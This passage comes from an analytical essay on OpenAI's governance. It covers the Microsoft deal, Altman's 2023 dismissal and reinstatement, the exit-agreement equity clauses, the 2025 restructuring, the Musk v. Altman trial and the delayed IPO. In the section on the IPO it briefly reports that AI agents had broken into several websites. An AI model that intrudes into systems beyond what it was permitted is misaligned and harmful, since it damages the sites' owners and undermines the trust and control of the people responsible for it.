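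The two companies also had to agree on what OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. A low estimate favored Microsoft because its capped claim would then be a larger share of the company. When the deal closed, OpenAI's implied valuation was $500 billion. The nonprofit's claim on everything above the caps would have been worth more at that valuation than at either bank's estimate.

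## Whether the nonprofit kept control and resisted commercial pressure

Besides its claim on the money, the nonprofit controlled the company. In the 2019 design, that control was supposed to stop investors and staff from pushing OpenAI towards whatever paid best. The board used it against OpenAI's management in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive, but he returned to the job five days later.

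### From research to products

In March 2019 OpenAI said that its work for now was research, "not commercial products". On 22 July it announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) acknowledged that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, but said that this "would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of the technology it developed on the way to AGI, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it.

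Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Kahn noted that some of the $1 billion might therefore go back to Microsoft as payment for computing. Brockman told him that Microsoft had the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not yet used it.

Licensing would have let OpenAI's researchers keep doing research while Microsoft dealt with customers. But in June 2020 OpenAI itself began selling access to its language model GPT-3, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT. A year later OpenAI was on course for $1 billion in revenue. Its 2019 statement began with the word "Today", so it broke no promise, and it could fairly say that sales paid for research that donations never would have. Still, TechCrunch's worry that OpenAI would start considering financial returns in its decisions looks well founded.

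It is less clear that the board made those decisions. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who joined the board in 2021, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the directors about ChatGPT's release. If she is right, the directors, whose job was to put the Charter ahead of revenue, had no proper chance to consider the product that changed OpenAI most.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

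Hoffman, Zilis and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left the board in 2023, leaving six directors: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. On 17 November, all the directors except Altman and Brockman voted to remove Altman. They told him on a video call a few minutes before the public announcement, which said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board.

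Investors had no vote on the dismissal. Microsoft had invested $13 billion by then, but it had no seat on the nonprofit's board, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* points out, so it had either never used the right Brockman described in 2019 or no longer had it. Up to this point the 2019 design was working as described. Directors with no duty to maximise profits had dismissed the head of a company worth more than $80 billion, and investors could not overrule them.

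Three days later Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman to lead a new research team with Brockman, who had resigned in support of him. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and apologised for his part in the dismissal. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been about to lead a purchase of OpenAI shares that valued the company at $86 billion, and the sale was now in doubt. Thrive and Microsoft reportedly wanted Altman back.

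The 2019 deal made the employees' threat easier to believe. A laboratory's staff cannot normally leave and resume their work elsewhere a week later, because they need enormous amounts of computing power. But Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology. If the staff had left, the board would have kept legal control of a nearly empty organisation, while its former employees built AGI at an ordinary company without OpenAI's Charter or its cap on profits. Giving in may well have been the better choice for directors whose first duty was to the mission.

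The directors who had fired Altman got some concessions. When he returned on 22 November, D'Angelo kept his board seat, Altman and Brockman lost theirs, and Altman accepted an investigation by outside lawyers. Taylor became chairman. In March 2024 the investigation concluded that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI did not release a written report.

It is hard to say how far money explains the revolt. Employees who hoped to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation had an obvious reason to want the old management back, and Piper's later view that the founders had underestimated this kind of pressure fits the events well. But the board also explained itself very badly, giving staff almost nothing to weigh against their loyalty to Altman. Toner's fuller account came six months later, too late to matter. If the board had published its evidence on the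 first day, it might have kept more of the staff on its side, so the 97% figure is weaker evidence of equity's influence than it appears.

### What departing staff had to sign

In May 2024 Piper reported that OpenAI had been using equity to keep former employees quiet. Willison (2024) quotes her first article, from 17 May, which described an exit agreement that forbade former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose all the equity they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars.

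Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any document. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

Piper's second article for Vox, on 22 May, made it harder to believe that Altman had not known about the equity clauses. She had obtained the incorporation documents for the company that held employees' equity, which Altman had signed in April 2023. They let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". Altman's signature does not prove that he knew this, since chief executives sometimes sign documents without reading them closely. OpenAI did not directly answer when Piper asked how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the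 provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Piper also found that OpenAI could make anyone's equity nearly worthless without cancelling it. Its shares did not trade on an exchange, so employees generally had to wait for the company to organise a sale. After one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI told him he would be ineligible for future sales. In two other cases, it gave people seven days to decide. A spokesperson told Piper that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change.

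OpenAI soon backed down, removing the non-disparagement clauses from its standard paperwork and releasing most former employees from those they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

The clauses matter to the 2019 debate because OpenAI was publishing less of its research, so outsiders increasingly depended on insiders to tell them whether it put the Charter first. OpenAI introduced equity to recruit people, but the equity also gave it leverage over them when they left. The silence of many former employees between 2019 and 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they had no complaints.

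### The plan to end nonprofit control, and its reversal

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company. The company would become a public benefit corporation, while the nonprofit would receive shares and spend its money on charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI complained that the existing structure kept the board from directly considering the interests of the people financing the mission. The structure did restrict the board in this way, and in 2019 OpenAI had presented that restriction as the purpose of the design.

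The Not For Private Gain letter, which former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed in April 2025, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. It mainly argued that the nonprofit existed to make sure AGI benefits everyone, and that no sum of money could serve this purpose as control of a leading AI company did. A charity for the homeless can sell its building and buy a better one, but it is much harder to name anything the nonprofit could have bought that would let it decide how OpenAI develops and releases AGI.

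The argument holds only if the nonprofit really had control. Someone who thinks the events of 2023 left the board with only formal power could reasonably prefer the shares. The critics replied, in effect, that the attorneys general should in that case repair the nonprofit's control instead of letting OpenAI buy it out.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Taylor said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The attorneys general had a strong position because they could go to court to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI's directors had been ready to give up the nonprofit's control, so people outside OpenAI deserve most of the credit for preserving it.

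The attorneys general let the new structure go ahead in October 2025, after OpenAI accepted several conditions. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

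The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. At the start he was the only Foundation director who was not also on the company's board, and OpenAI had a year to raise that number to at least two. Because of this overlap, most of the Foundation's directors would be voting on their own seats if they wanted to remove the company's directors.

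A single board had already run both the nonprofit and the partnership since 2019, so the larger change is in the directors' duties. Under the partnership agreement, the Charter came ahead of investors' returns in every decision. OpenAI now says the company must advance its mission and "consider the broader interests of all stakeholders", including shareholders. Directors must still set aside shareholders' financial interests in favor of the mission, but only on safety and security issues. Many decisions that matter to the public, such as what to charge or which governments to work with, may not count as either.

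### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. He accused them of enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the purpose for which he had given $38 million. His lawyers argued that the nonprofit had become a "shell" once its staff and intellectual property moved to the company in 2019. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers replied that his gifts had no conditions and that he had supported a for-profit subsidiary himself.

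AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026) reports that Brockman, who had defended the hybrid to Piper in 2019, testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money. His stake was about 3.5% of the company at its $852 billion valuation at the time. A cap set as a multiple of money invested makes no sense for someone who invested nothing, and OpenAI had never published the terms it used for staff. Reuters' *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman* (2026) reports that Brockman also disclosed closer financial ties to Altman than were publicly known.

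In 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit arm, Brockman wrote in his private journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, confronted him with the entry and asked why he had not given the bulk of his stake to the Foundation, according to BloombergIndustry Group's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The entry shows that Brockman was thinking about personal wealth while helping to redesign a charity. He could also have believed in its mission, but the entry gives outsiders a good reason not to rely on the founders' sincerity.

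Musk's own motives looked no purer. Altman testified that in 2017 Musk had insisted on complete control of the proposed company. Musk said he wanted it only for the early days, but would not commit to that in a contract. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman recalls that when the co-founders asked what would happen to this control if Musk died, he suggested it might pass to his children. Altman was a defendant and had a strong incentive to tell this story. If it is accurate, Musk was poorly placed to complain about a private company taking over the charity's work, though this doesn't affect whether his complaint was right.

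On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued after the three-year limit had passed. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the finding confirmed the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury had made no such finding. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that it also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with a breach or whether Musk's attempts to poach OpenAI's staff counted against him.

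If Musk had won, OpenAI and Microsoft could have been forced to pay the Foundation up to $150 billion. He had also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to dismantle the company. His lawyers said they would appeal.

### How much the Foundation's control is worth now

OpenAI's best argument is that investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company whose directors they cannot choose. In an ordinary company, shareholders who thought the board was being too cautious could vote it out. At OpenAI they would have to persuade the Foundation, which has the legal power to replace every director and to block a release. It also counts in OpenAI's favour that in 2025 the company gave up a plan to end this arrangement.

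Altman says the structure is already affecting decisions. CBS News reported that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, but in September Altman ruled one out for that year. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety. AI agents had recently broken into several websites, and OpenAI was discussing a slowdown with its competitors. Altman said OpenAI had put up with its "incredibly complicated structure" for moments like this, when it might have to act against its shareholders' interests.

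The delay also had commercial explanations. Ma notes that OpenAI was already leaning towards waiting in June, when SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply after their debut and markets were unsettled. By December OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027, and it had cut a private fundraising plan from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The delay would be much better evidence for Altman's claim if investors had been eager to buy.

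The critics' best argument is still November 2023. The board used its legal power to fire Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days under pressure from employees and investors who had no legal power over the decision. Critics say that control is nominal if it fails when the board uses it against management, and that the Foundation's right to remove directors is the same kind of power. The pressure is also far greater now, because many employees have much more to lose. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026, about ten times its valuation in late 2023.

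The Foundation now has a similar problem, because almost all its wealth is in OpenAI shares. If stopping a release cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose $13 billion even at the $130 billion its stake was worth at the time of the deal. That is several hundred times what it gave away in 2025. Its directors are not supposed to let this influence their decisions on safety, but they would know how much the Foundation stood to lose.

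The critics are probably right that another attempt to dismiss a popular chief executive would fail, because employees could leave together. They are less convincing about decisions that do not depend on the staff's cooperation, since employees cannot approve a merger or change the company's constitution by threatening to resign. The attorneys general also have written conditions to enforce, which they did not have in 2023. Stopping a release falls between these cases, because the people who built the model might see the decision as prudent or as an insult.

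### Representative governance

Brockman told Piper in 2019 that the structure lacked representative governance. In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic decision-making about AI, and in 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave and changed some of its rules in response. Both were consultations in which OpenAI chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. The Foundation's existing board selects its directors, and nobody outside gained a vote.

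The attorneys general of Delaware and California are the closest thing OpenAI has to representative oversight. Both are elected, but they answer only to their own states' voters, which falls short of the broad representation Brockman had in mind.
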